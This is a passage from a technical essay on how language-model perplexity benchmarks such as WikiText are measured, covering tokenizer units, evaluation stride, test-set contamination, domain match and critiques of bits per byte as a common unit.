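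At an illustrative 1.15 tokens per word, scores of 19.44 and 16.44 per token become 30.3 and 25.0 per word, both well above 19.93. A shorter stride and the reversible rules could account for much of the remaining gap. The second set of scores supposedly used a stride of 32, which gives each token an average of 1,007.5 tokens of preceding text. joeshmoe0112358 doubts this because he gets close to the paper's figures with non-overlapping windows and much lower ones with overlap. If his scores are averages per token, as they seem to be, this objection fails, because averaging per token instead of per word lowers the score, a long stride raises it, and the two effects roughly cancel.

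One user who did divide by the benchmark's own count reported a perplexity of 48.4 for the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, against the published 37.50 (Lightrun, *Perplexity number of wikitext-103 on gpt-2 don't match the paper*, a copy of a 2019 GitHub discussion). The gap is 0.255 nats per word. If the user's windows did not overlap, Hugging Face's measurement suggests that a stride of 512 would have closed about 0.19 nats of it, and a stride of 32 would have closed more. The user does not state the stride, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

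### Longer context as measurement or method

Context lengths have grown over the years, and Ho and colleagues did not control for this growth. They combined published relations between context length and loss, one of them for Meta's Llama 2 models, with approximate context lengths for each year, and estimated that longer contexts lowered the loss by a few per cent a year. By their rough estimate, this was 10 to 60 per cent of the yearly reduction from better methods.

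This calculation probably overstates the effect on the benchmarks in their dataset, because the test documents are short. WikiText's 60 test articles average about 4,100 words, so a context of 100,000 tokens can't help much more than one of 6,000. Penn Treebank's news stories average about 430 words. A context longer than that adds text from other stories, which helps a model predict the formatting and the newspaper's style but is little help with the current subject. Most of the benefit from longer contexts on these benchmarks should therefore have come while context windows were still shorter than the documents.

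Whether that benefit counts as progress depends on how the model got the additional text. Changing the stride affects only the measurement, because the trained model stays the same. But a model that can use 8,000 tokens predicts documents better than an older one that could use only 500. Using that much text required new methods, such as FlashAttention, which speeds up the transformer's comparisons between tokens, and Ho and colleagues reasonably regard much of the gain as progress.

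But part of the gain also comes from computation that their accounting leaves out. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × P × D, ignores the cost of comparing each token with the preceding ones. For a standard transformer, this cost relative to the rest is approximately

context length / (12 × vector length)

where the vector length is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The largest GPT-2 uses 1,600, so the comparisons add about 5 per cent to its computation at 1,024 tokens. At 8,192 tokens they would add 43 per cent. A study that ignores this would credit the lower loss entirely to better methods.

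Context length also affects estimates of how much a single invention improved language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7). They note that transformers may use long contexts better than recurrent networks do, so tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger advantage. A recurrent network can carry its summary of earlier text from one window to the next, whereas a transformer scored with non-overlapping windows starts each window without any earlier text. Estimates of the transformer's advantage based on the same two models could therefore differ depending only on the stride.

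## Wikipedia text in the training data

OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, but most developers of later general models kept it in theirs. This affects WikiText scores because the benchmark's 60 test articles are public Wikipedia pages, and anyone who downloads Wikipedia downloads them too. Training data can lower a model's perplexity on these articles in three ways:

- It may contain the test articles themselves, which the model then partly remembers. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers near copies, such as a later version of an article or a copy on another website.
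- It may contain other Wikipedia articles, which teach the model the site's style and often mention the same people and places.
- It may contain similar prose from elsewhere, such as textbooks or edited non-fiction.

If the training data contains the test articles, which is called contamination, the score no longer measures how well a model predicts new text. Training on other Wikipedia articles or similar prose improves domain match, the resemblance between training text and test text. This helps the model predict unseen Wikipedia articles, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of text.

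### From removing Wikipedia to including it

Radford and colleagues left Wikipedia out of the training data because so many benchmarks draw on it. To measure the remaining overlap, they converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation, and calculated the share of each test set's 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) that also occurred in the training data. They also calculated the share that occurred in each benchmark's own training set.

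| Test set | Overlap with GPT-2's training data | Overlap with the benchmark's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.88% | 2.67% |
| WikiText-2 | 1.63% | 0.66% |
| WikiText-103 | 2.42% | 9.09% |
| One Billion Word | 3.75% | 13.19% |

WikiText-103's training set contains almost four times as much of the benchmark's test text as GPT-2's training data does. One of the 60 test articles is also in the training set, and Wikipedia's editors reuse paragraphs across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War. The duplicated article can't have changed scores much. If it is of average length and a model with a perplexity of 20 predicted it perfectly, the loss would fall by a sixtieth, or 0.05 nats, which would lower perplexity by 5 per cent. The real effect must be smaller, because models don't predict the article perfectly.

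WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles but different overlaps with GPT-2's data. The unknown-word symbol probably explains the difference, since a run of words containing it rarely matches ordinary text. WikiText-2 replaces about 4.9 per cent more of the words with this symbol, so the probability that a run of eight words contains none of the additional replacements is 0.951^8, or 0.67. Multiplying WikiText-103's overlap of 2.42 per cent by 0.67 gives 1.62 per cent, almost exactly the figure reported for WikiText-2. Counts of this kind therefore understate the overlap for any benchmark with many unknown-word symbols, including Penn Treebank.

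Radford and colleagues measured how overlap with the training data affected results on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Leaving out every example with any overlap raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

Later in 2019, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues trained the models in *Megatron-LM* (2019) on 174 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages. They removed the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103's test set, but up to 10.8 per cent of the test set's 8-grams still occurred in the training text. They regard this as acceptable because it is close to the 9.09 per cent overlap between the test set and WikiText-103's own training set.

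Shoeybi and colleagues' smallest model, with 355 million parameters, had a perplexity of 19.31 on WikiText-103. That is 27 per cent lower than the 26.37 of GPT-2's 345-million-parameter version, which has almost the same size and design. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap, since the test articles had been removed from the training data. But besides training on Wikipedia, Shoeybi and colleagues used more than four times as much text than GPT-2 had, and they scored the test set with overlapping windows, which lower perplexity.

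OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on data that included Wikipedia, and left the Wikipedia-based tests out of its published results. The Pile, a public training collection by Gao and colleagues, contains the English Wikipedia as of March 2020, and each full pass through the collection includes it three times. Gao and colleagues removed no benchmark text, arguing that nobody can foresee which benchmarks people will use, and asked users to remove overlaps themselves. A WikiText score for a model trained on the Pile may be contaminated unless the model's developers filtered the data.

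### The Pile comparison

In their 2024 study of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues illustrate the effect of training data with two perplexities from Gao and colleagues, who trained three models with the same design and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes of text. The model trained on CC-100, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity of 8.27, and the model trained on the Pile had a perplexity of 5.59. Gao and colleagues trained the third model on unfiltered English text from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that is the source of CC-100.

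These values are far below GPT-2's 17.48 on WikiText-103, partly because they are calculated per GPT-2 token instead of per word. Shoeybi and colleagues count 270,329 tokens and 245,566 words in WikiText-103's test set, or 1.10 tokens per word. At that ratio, 5.59 per token is 6.7 per word, and 8.27 is 10.2. The largest Megatron-LM model, which has 8.3 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much text, scores 10.81 per word, so the difference in units can't fully explain the low values.

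The same paper provides a check, because Gao and colleagues also scored the three models on Wikipedia articles that they had held out of the Pile. The last column of the table gives these results as perplexity per token, converted using the paper's figure of 0.2373 tokens per byte for Wikipedia.

| Training text | WikiText, perplexity per token | Held-out Wikipedia, bits per byte | Held-out Wikipedia, perplexity per token |
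|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 0.896 | 13.7 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 1.181 | 31.5 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 11.75 | 1.025 | 20.0 |

WikiText and the held-out articles should be about equally difficult. The 762-million-parameter GPT-2 scored 17.5 per token on held-out Wikipedia, and Hugging Face measured 16.4 to 19.4 for the same model on WikiText-2. The Pile model should therefore score around 14 on WikiText too, not 5.59. An unusual divisor in the WikiText column would not explain the discrepancy, since it would change all three log perplexities by the same factor, and the factors range from 1.2 to 1.6. The models' order also changes. CC-100 is ahead of unfiltered Common Crawl on WikiText but far behind it on held-out Wikipedia.

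Something in the WikiText evaluation remains unexplained, so the fall from 8.27 to 5.59 is a poor measure of the size of the effect. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the Pile model also did best on held-out Wikipedia. CC-100 is also an odd baseline, because its creators scored web pages with a model trained on Wikipedia and discarded those with very high or very low perplexity. Gao and colleagues suspect that this removed both the text most similar to Wikipedia and the text least similar to it.

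The comparison can't isolate memorised test text either. Before training, Gao and colleagues removed overlaps with the test sets from all three samples, using the filter developed for GPT-3, which detects shared runs of 13 words. If the filter worked, none of the models had seen the test articles, but the paper does not show how many it missed, if any.

Contamination would have been too small to explain the difference even without a filter. Wikipedia makes up 1.53 per cent of the Pile by weight, so a random sample of 40 gigabytes contains about 0.6 gigabytes of Wikipedia text, or 9 per cent of the English Wikipedia. The sample would include about five of the 60 test articles, not counting copies on other sites. Perfect recall of those five would reduce the total loss by about 9 per cent, but the Pile model's reported loss is 19 per cent lower than the CC-100 model's.

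The comparison also does not separate the effect of Wikipedia text from that of similar prose. The Pile has 22 components, including books, research papers and patents, and any of them could help a model predict encyclopaedia articles. Training another model on the Pile without its Wikipedia component would show how much Wikipedia contributes.

### How much domain match is worth

Training on the Pile instead of unfiltered Common Crawl lowered perplexity by 31 per cent on held-out Wikipedia text but by only 9 per cent on held-out web pages. If the gain on web pages reflects generally better training text, domain match lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by roughly a further 25 per cent.

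OpenAI's models provide a second estimate, because GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia and GPT-3's included it. Gao and colleagues scored both on the Pile's test text. The table compares the largest GPT-2 with the four GPT-3 models then on sale, and the final column shows how much further perplexity fell on Wikipedia than on web pages.

| Model | Wikipedia, perplexity per token | Web pages, perplexity per token | Additional fall on Wikipedia |
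|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | 16.8 | 17.0 | |
| GPT-3 "ada" | 12.9 | 16.2 | 20% |
| GPT-3 "babbage" | 9.9 | 13.0 | 23% |
| GPT-3 "curie" | 7.8 | 10.8 | 26% |
| GPT-3 "davinci" | 5.7 | 8.5 | 32% |

The additional fall depends on which web pages serve as the baseline. With pages that Reddit users had linked to, the kind of text GPT-2 was trained on, the fall is 13 per cent for the smallest GPT-3 model and 22 per cent for the largest. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, a fall of 13 to 32 per cent corresponds to between one and four years of progress.

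These figures include some contamination. The articles were held out of the Pile but not out of GPT-3's training data, which probably contained many of them. The effect grows with model size, as expected if larger models memorize more of their training data. But larger models may also learn more from related articles, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Paloma's controls

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, present a perplexity benchmark built to make such comparisons cleaner. It has 546 kinds of text from 16 sources, including WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank, and five rules for anyone who uses it:

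- Remove training documents that contain test text.
- Train all models on the documents in the same order, where possible, because models remember recent text better.
- Choose test samples large enough to keep chance variation small. Paloma aims for a million tokens from each source and at least 100,000 for each kind of text.
- Use the same vocabulary for all models, or bits per byte where that is impossible.
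- Score each document separately, in windows that do not overlap.

Magnusson and colleagues look for paragraphs that occur in both the training data and the test data. They ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, which can match by chance, and make an exception for program code, where short lines often recur. They delete every training document that contains any matching paragraph. According to the paper, no earlier perplexity benchmark had removed contamination from all of the training data.

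A filter that matches exact paragraphs misses a Wikipedia paragraph if an editor has changed even one word. WikiText's spaces around punctuation could have the same effect unless the filter normalizes the spacing before comparing the texts. GPT-3's filter is less sensitive to edits, because a long paragraph with one changed word still shares many runs of 13 words with the original.

Paloma measures domain match rather than trying to remove it. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens from six different collections, keeping everything else the same. Models trained only on Common Crawl text improved less consistently on some kinds of text as training went on. Formatting alone can greatly change perplexity. One model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one source and 391,171 on research papers from another source with overlapping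 content.

### Inserting test text on purpose

The direct way to measure contamination is to add known text to the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies and several test sets. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. For each model, they trained another of the same size on the same data without the insertions.

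The Wikipedia passages are the closest match to WikiText. They came from articles about recent events, written after the rest of the training data was collected, so the models were unlikely to have seen them elsewhere. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on these passages was significantly lower when the training data contained four copies of them. A stricter test of memory, whether a model can reproduce a passage, showed differences only at 16 copies or more. Wei and colleagues graph the losses but don't list the values.

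Their other results show what strengthens or weakens the effect:

- The larger model remembered more after the same number of copies.
- Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened the effect of the same number of copies.
- Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no trace in the final model, while text inserted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than text spread over the whole run.
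- Seeing some questions from a test set gave little or no help with other questions from the same set.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures the loss on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, after adding copies of the whole test set to the training data. A single copy lowered the loss, and it fell further with more copies and with larger models. Training on fresh text weakened the effect, and when models were trained on far more data than usual, the larger ones lost the advantage more easily.

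The paper also converts the advantage into an equivalent amount of compute. A model that remembers the test set can reach a loss below E, the scaling law's floor for unseen text, so a single copy of the test set in the training data could lower the loss more than infinite compute would. This result relies on extrapolating the scaling law far beyond the experiments, but it shows why a contaminated score should not be converted into saved compute. The equation Ho and colleagues prefer has no floor, so it would convert such a score into a large but finite gain.

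### Does one pass over a page matter?

Each page appears only once or a few times in a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens, which may hardly change the model's loss on that page. The Hubble experiments partly support this objection. The researchers report a significant fall in loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in 100 billion tokens, even for their larger model, but the effect was weaker with more training text.

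Whether real models had that much exposure depends on how often their developers repeated Wikipedia. Shoeybi and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, and a full pass through their data took 68,507 steps, so training covered each remaining article about 4.4 times. One pass through the Pile, about 395 billion tokens, includes three copies of Wikipedia.

| Training run | Copies of each article | Training tokens (billions) | Copies per 100 billion tokens |
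|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, fall in loss detected | 4 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Megatron-LM | 4.4 | 157 | 2.8 |
| The Pile, one full pass | 3 | 395 | 0.8 |

Exposure in Megatron-LM was fairly close to the level that had a detectable effect in Hubble, so removing the test articles was a sensible precaution. Exposure in one pass through the Pile was only about a fifth of that level. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, memorized test articles probably lowered WikiText scores only slightly. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters may memorize more, and copies of Wikipedia on other websites increase exposure.

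Other studies did find effects from a single copy. In Hubble, one copy in 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three of the inserted test sets, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* also found an effect on loss after one copy, though it includes models of only 34 and 93 million parameters, which train on much less text, so each copy is a larger share of their training data. A lack of statistical significance also doesn't rule out an effect. A 3 per cent fall in perplexity could be hard to detect but would equal more than three months of progress at 10 per cent a year.

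The timing of exposure also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to benchmark questions early in training and found that their effect on accuracy faded as training went on. When the answers were repeated 144 times, the effect was still significant after further training five times as long as the standard recommendation for a model of that size. The effect also remained significant at the lowest number of repetitions but not at those in between, which suggests that some of these measurements are noisy.

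The objection is therefore reasonable for contamination in large, varied collections. It does not apply to domain match, because a model can learn how Wikipedia articles are written even if its developer removed every test article from the training data. The Pile contains about 1.6 billion tokens of distinct Wikipedia text, about 15 times as much as WikiText-103's training set.

### Too poor in 2019, too good afterwards

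Before 2019, nearly all models with WikiText scores had trained on WikiText itself, so all of their training text came from Wikipedia, the same source as the test text. GPT-2's training data then contained no Wikipedia text. Its score of 17.48 on WikiText-103 barely beat the earlier record of 18.3, partly because earlier models had the advantage of training on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia text had lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 20 per cent, it would have scored about 14.

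After GPT-2, developers added Wikipedia to the training data of general models, which regained the advantage of training on text like the test text. Some probably improved their scores slightly more by training on the test articles themselves. General models' scores were therefore too poor at first and too good later, which makes their improvement look faster than it was.

Ho and colleagues include improvements in data quality in their measure of progress, so this change counts as better methods in their equation. But adding Wikipedia to the training data improves a model's predictions of Wikipedia in particular, so a benchmark drawn from that site exaggerates how much the model has improved at predicting text in general.

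The small number of models involved limits the effect on their estimate. Most models in their dataset were trained only on the benchmark's training set, and refitting with only these models barely changed the doubling time. General models are mostly among the others, but they are also some of the newest and largest in the dataset, so each can influence the fitted trend more than a typical model does.

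## Bits per byte and its critics

The general models released since GPT-2 use different tokenizers, so comparing them requires a common unit. Most researchers now use bits per byte. Gao and colleagues preferred it for the Pile in 2020 because of its "invariance to different tokenization schemes".

Bits per byte fixes the main fault of token-level perplexity, because two models that assign the same probability to every text get the same score even if their tokenizers split the text differently.

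Many researchers call bits per byte "tokenizer-agnostic". Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works, including the Pile and *TokEval*, that describe it this way or as a fair comparison, and they argue that both descriptions are wrong.

### What an untrained model scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo start by writing bits per byte as a product:

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

They then consider a model that has learned nothing and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With V entries in the vocabulary, every token costs log₂ V bits, so

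bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which reduces the number of tokens per byte but increases the number of bits per token. If the two changes cancelled out, all untrained models would get the same score. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on English web pages with BPE vocabularies of every size from 256 to about a million. The table shows the smallest vocabulary, the largest, and the one with the lowest score, with tokens per byte calculated from the other columns.

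| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Tokens per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 0.222 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 0.197 | 3.93 |

As the vocabulary grows to about 24,000 entries, the average length of a token rises faster than the number of bits per token. From there to a million entries, the number of tokens falls by only 12 per cent, while the bits per token rise by 37 per cent.

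The untrained models differ because BPE has already learned something from the text used to build its vocabulary. For example, if "the" with a space before it is a single token, an untrained model with a vocabulary of 24,114 entries gives these four bytes a probability of 1 in 24,114, while an untrained byte model gives them 1 in 4.3 billion. A tokenizer that learns nothing from text, such as one that cuts it into fixed-length blocks of bytes, gives an untrained model 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

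The best vocabulary size depends on the text. It is 504 entries for Hindi, 8,271 for program code, 26,977 for French and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still at its lowest near a million entries. How the vocabulary is built also matters. SuperBPE, a variant of BPE whose tokens can span several words, gives an untrained model a score 0.88 bits per byte lower than ordinary BPE does when both have 200,000 entries.

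### Comparing each model with a baseline

One way to remove this head start is to compare each model with a simple baseline that uses the same tokenizer. Roh, Oh and Lee (2020), in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes*, proposed a unigram model, which knows how often each token occurs but ignores the preceding text. They divide a model's perplexity by the unigram model's. Tao and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio in their 2024 paper *Scaling laws with vocabulary*:

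unigram-normalised loss = (model's loss per token) − (unigram model's loss per token)

The result is negative for any model that predicts better than the baseline, and lower is better.

The normalised measure has an advantage on text full of very common symbols. One line of the Penn Treebank test set consists mostly of "N", the symbol that replaces numbers. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, this line had the second-lowest perplexity of any sentence but ranked only 166th on the normalised measure, because such a common symbol is easy to predict.

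Roh and colleagues also claim that the measure does not depend on vocabulary size. In their proof, they replace a word with two interchangeable words, each used half the time. This halves both the model's probability and the word's frequency, so their ratio stays the same. They also removed rare words from a vocabulary of 44,000 and found that the normalised measure changed less than perplexity did. But neither the proof nor the experiment covers a tokenizer that splits one word into several tokens.

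Schaeffer and Koyejo show what happens in that case by rewriting the formula:

unigram-normalised loss = (bytes per token) × ln 2 × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

The number of bytes per token depends on the tokenizer, so this score has the same fault as token-level perplexity: it varies with the tokenizer even when the predictions don't. In the earlier example with tokenizers A and B, both models have a total loss of 3,900 nats. If both unigram models have a total loss of 9,000 nats on the same passage, each model improves on its baseline by 5,100 nats. Dividing by tokenizer A's 1,300 tokens gives a score of −3.92, while dividing by tokenizer B's 1,150 gives −4.43. The second model appears better although it makes the same predictions.

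The vocabulary-size term that Ho and colleagues added to their equation has the same weakness, since it too adjusts an average per token.

### A correlation that came from model size

Tao and colleagues defended the unigram-normalised loss by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. On a single text, bits per character is bits per byte multiplied by a constant, so a correlation this high suggests that the unigram-normalised loss and bits per byte are almost interchangeable.

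Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and matched each one to a model size. The models had between 33 million and 1.13 billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. Larger models score better on both measures, which produces a strong correlation even if the best vocabulary on one measure is not the best on the other. Among models of the same size, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. With each size's average subtracted from both measures, the correlation over all 56 points was 0.057.

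The choice between the two measures affects which vocabulary size looks best. At every model size, Tao and colleagues found that bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary they tried, 96,256 entries, while the unigram-normalised loss was lowest somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128 entries.

### Three properties that cannot all hold

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no other measure can solve the problem completely. They list three properties that one might want:

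- **Only the truth scores best.** With a given tokenizer, a model gets the best expected score only if its probabilities match those of the real text.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

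The proof takes two tokenizers, A and B, that lose no information and whose untrained models make different predictions. It then shows that the three properties contradict each other:

1. Imagine a language in which every text occurs exactly as often as A's untrained model predicts. For this language, that model is the truth.
2. Because tokenizer A loses no information, some other model that uses it can copy the predictions of B's untrained model.
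3. By the first property, A's untrained model scores better than the copy.
4. By the second property, the copy gets the same score as B's untrained model.
5. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's, which contradicts the third property.

The table shows which property each measure gives up.

| Measure | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
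|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unigram-normalised loss | Yes | No | Yes, if a unigram model counts as untrained |

The theorem has a narrow scope. The third property requires a tie on every possible kind of text, and the proof uses an imagined language that is nothing like English. On a single text, untrained models with different tokenizers can come very close to a tie, as those with vocabularies on either side of 24,114 entries do. The proof also allows any model that could exist in principle, however large.

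Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that the choice of measure determines which question a researcher can answer. Bits per byte shows which combination of tokenizer and model can encode a text in the fewest bits. They accept that it works well for this purpose, and that several of the papers they criticise use it this way.

### Bits per byte and task scores

Their other objection is that a lower score doesn't mean a more capable model. They tested this with models Meister released with *TokEval*. The models all have 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, but use 85 different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the reference answers, and compared it with the models' task scores. If lower bits per byte always meant better results, the correlations would be close to −1.

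| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.30 |

Random variation between training runs partly explains these weak correlations. With the measured noise, even a perfect relationship would produce correlations of only about 0.5 on MBPP and 0.9 on BLiMP. But every correlation in the table is less than half the maximum possible with that noise.

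Bits per byte counts bits that have no effect on the task. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question a combined probability of 1/16, and half of that goes to the correct one. Encoding the correct answer then takes 5 bits, of which 4 are for answering with one of the options and 1 is for choosing among them. A tokenizer that raises the combined probability to 1/8 reduces the total by one bit without changing which option the model picks. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts for 49 trained models on four benchmarks. In every test, less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from choosing among the options.

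Tomasz Limisiewicz, another tokenization researcher, replied on X in October 2026 that bits per byte should be measured on text held out from the training mixture, not on the benchmarks themselves. He argues that bits per byte measured this way is "a good early signal" of performance, though an imperfect one.

Schaeffer and Koyejo's figures partly support him. On held-out text from the training mixture, bits per byte had a correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores, close to the strongest possible given the noise in those scores. But the correlation was only −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP. When bits per byte was measured on multilingual text, the correlation with MBPP was +0.36, so models that predicted this text worse tended to write better programs. Schaeffer and Koyejo add that if a score on one kind of text correlates with performance on a task based on another, this doesn't show that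 the score measures the ability the task tests.

### Does the head start distort progress?

A better tokenizer is an improvement in methods, so an estimate of overall progress should include the compute it saves. Bits per byte includes that saving, but a measure that gave all untrained models the same score would leave out part of it.

The head start also largely disappears during training. Wang and colleagues compared byte models with subword models that had 49,152 vocabulary entries. On Schaeffer and Koyejo's English text, an untrained byte model scores 8 bits per byte, and an untrained BPE model with a vocabulary of that size scores between 3.24 and 3.47. The byte models therefore began more than 4 bits per byte behind, yet after training they had lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters. Two additional techniques that Wang and colleagues gave the byte models contributed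 to this result.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that most of the remaining difference arises because a byte model makes more predictions on the same text and so uses more computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times for each prediction, most of that difference disappeared.

The weak correlations with task scores matter more if the aim is to measure usefulness. A new tokenizer that improves bits per byte by a few per cent may not improve task scores. But the *TokEval* models were all trained on the same documents with similar amounts of compute, so they probably differ little in ability. The models in the record of progress differ enormously in size and training data, and a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which Schaeffer and Koyejo cite, found that bits per character tracks benchmark scores across released models that differ this much.

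The objection still matters in three situations:

- Researchers who test an architecture still need a common tokenizer, because bits per byte can't separate the tokenizer's contribution from the architecture's.
- A tokenizer built from Wikipedia text gives a head start on WikiText that may not carry over to other text. This is another form of domain match.
- Very small or briefly trained models may not yet have made up for a poor starting point. A scaling law fitted to such models could exaggerate the benefit of a tokenizer.

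None of this justifies going back to perplexity per token, which lacks two of the three properties.

### One text, many tokenizations

Bits per byte also inherits the small error that comes from counting only the version of a text that the tokenizer actually produces. The full probability of the text is the sum over all versions:

p(text) = p(version 1) + p(version 2) + …

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for scoring a model on the total probability it gives a text, summed over all the ways of splitting that text into tokens. They estimated this sum from 128 tokenisations of each document. They trained one model on English news and another on German news, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, and reported perplexity per word.

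| Test text | Usual perplexity | Best estimate with other versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.56 | −0.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | −0.8% |
| English research abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | −1.9% |
| German web pages | 194.02 | 192.21 | −0.9% |

The gap between the usual score and the full sum over tokenizations is larger on text unlike the training data, where the tokenizer's usual choice is more often a poor one. The real gaps may be slightly larger than these estimates, because sampling tends to underestimate the sum. Some of the cruder estimates for German were worse than the usual score, which is impossible for the full sum because it includes the usual tokenization.

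About five tokenizations of a document contribute most of the summed probability. Models give a much higher probability to a repeated word when it is split the same way as before, so most alternative tokenizations are very improbable. On the English news test, the loss on a repeated word averaged 2.59 nats if it was split as before and 16.69 nats if it was split differently.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of newer models. In most cases the gap was no more than 0.5 per cent of the log-likelihood, though it was larger for text with long, complex words. Cao and Rimell give percentages of perplexity instead. The largest gap in the table, 1.9 per cent of perplexity, is only 0.36 per cent of the log-likelihood, so the two papers agree well.

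An error of this size hardly affects estimates of progress. With the illustrative scaling exponent of 0.15 and no floor, a loss 0.5 per cent too high corresponds to about 3 per cent less compute. If effective compute doubles every eight months, that is less than two weeks of progress.

### Bytes in other scripts

The divisor causes a larger problem when the texts are in different languages. A Latin letter usually takes one byte, but a Khmer character takes three. If one model needs 120 bits to predict a 120-byte English sentence and another needs 120 bits to predict a 240-byte translation, the first scores 1.0 bits per byte and the second 0.5, although both needed the same number of bits for the same meaning.

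*Apples to Apples?* measures this bias with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other. The rank correlation between a language's bits per byte and the number of bytes in its test text was −0.94, so languages with longer encodings almost always scored better. Chinese, which needs few bytes for the same content, came last. Bits per character had a similar bias, and its correlation with the number of characters was −0.81.

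The paper recommends comparing the total loss on sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by length. This total did not correlate significantly with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. According to the paper, bits per byte is still suitable for comparing tokenizers within one language.

### Rescoring current models on WikiText-2

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Taylor and McCoy measured how much tokenizers distort comparisons between recent models. They scored models from several companies on WikiText-2 and converted the results to a common unit. The post's abstract mentions 19 models, but its table lists 18.

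Their common unit is the token of Llama 3, whose tokenizer cuts the test set into 288,768 pieces. For a model whose own tokenizer produces n pieces, averaging the total loss over Llama 3's tokens instead gives

normalised perplexity = (perplexity)^(n / 288,768)

This is the same as converting subword perplexity to word-level perplexity, with Llama 3's tokens in place of words. It must also give the same ranking as bits per byte, because

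normalised perplexity = 2^((bytes / 288,768) × bits per byte)

and the number of bytes is the same for every model. The next table checks this for four models. The post does not give the number of bytes, so the last column assumes 4.5 bytes per Llama 3 token, close to the 4.6 that *zip2zip* reports for web pages. A different assumption would multiply the whole column by a constant.

| Model | Tokens | Reported perplexity | Normalised perplexity | Bits per byte |
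|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 | 0.515 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | 6.26 | 6.68 | 0.609 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 0.595 |

Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, appears to be well ahead of Gemma but falls slightly behind it after the conversion. Qwen and Llama also change places. Among all 18 models, four neighbouring pairs switch order.

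The largest correction is 21.6 per cent, for Mixtral 8x7B, whose tokenizer produces 13.8 per cent more tokens than Llama 3's. If perplexity falls by 10 per cent a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, this equals almost two years of progress. The larger Mixtral 8x22B has the same tokenizer but a correction of only 16.3 per cent, because its perplexity is lower.

The size of the largest correction also depends on the reference tokenizer. With Mixtral's tokenizer, it would be a fall of 24.6 per cent, for Llama 3.2 1B. Bits per byte needs no reference model, so results from different papers are easier to compare.

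Neither conversion corrects for differences in context. Five of the six token counts in the post are multiples of 512, which suggests the software divided the text into windows of 512 tokens. If so, each window covers 12 per cent less text for Mixtral than for Llama 3, so Mixtral has less preceding text to predict from.

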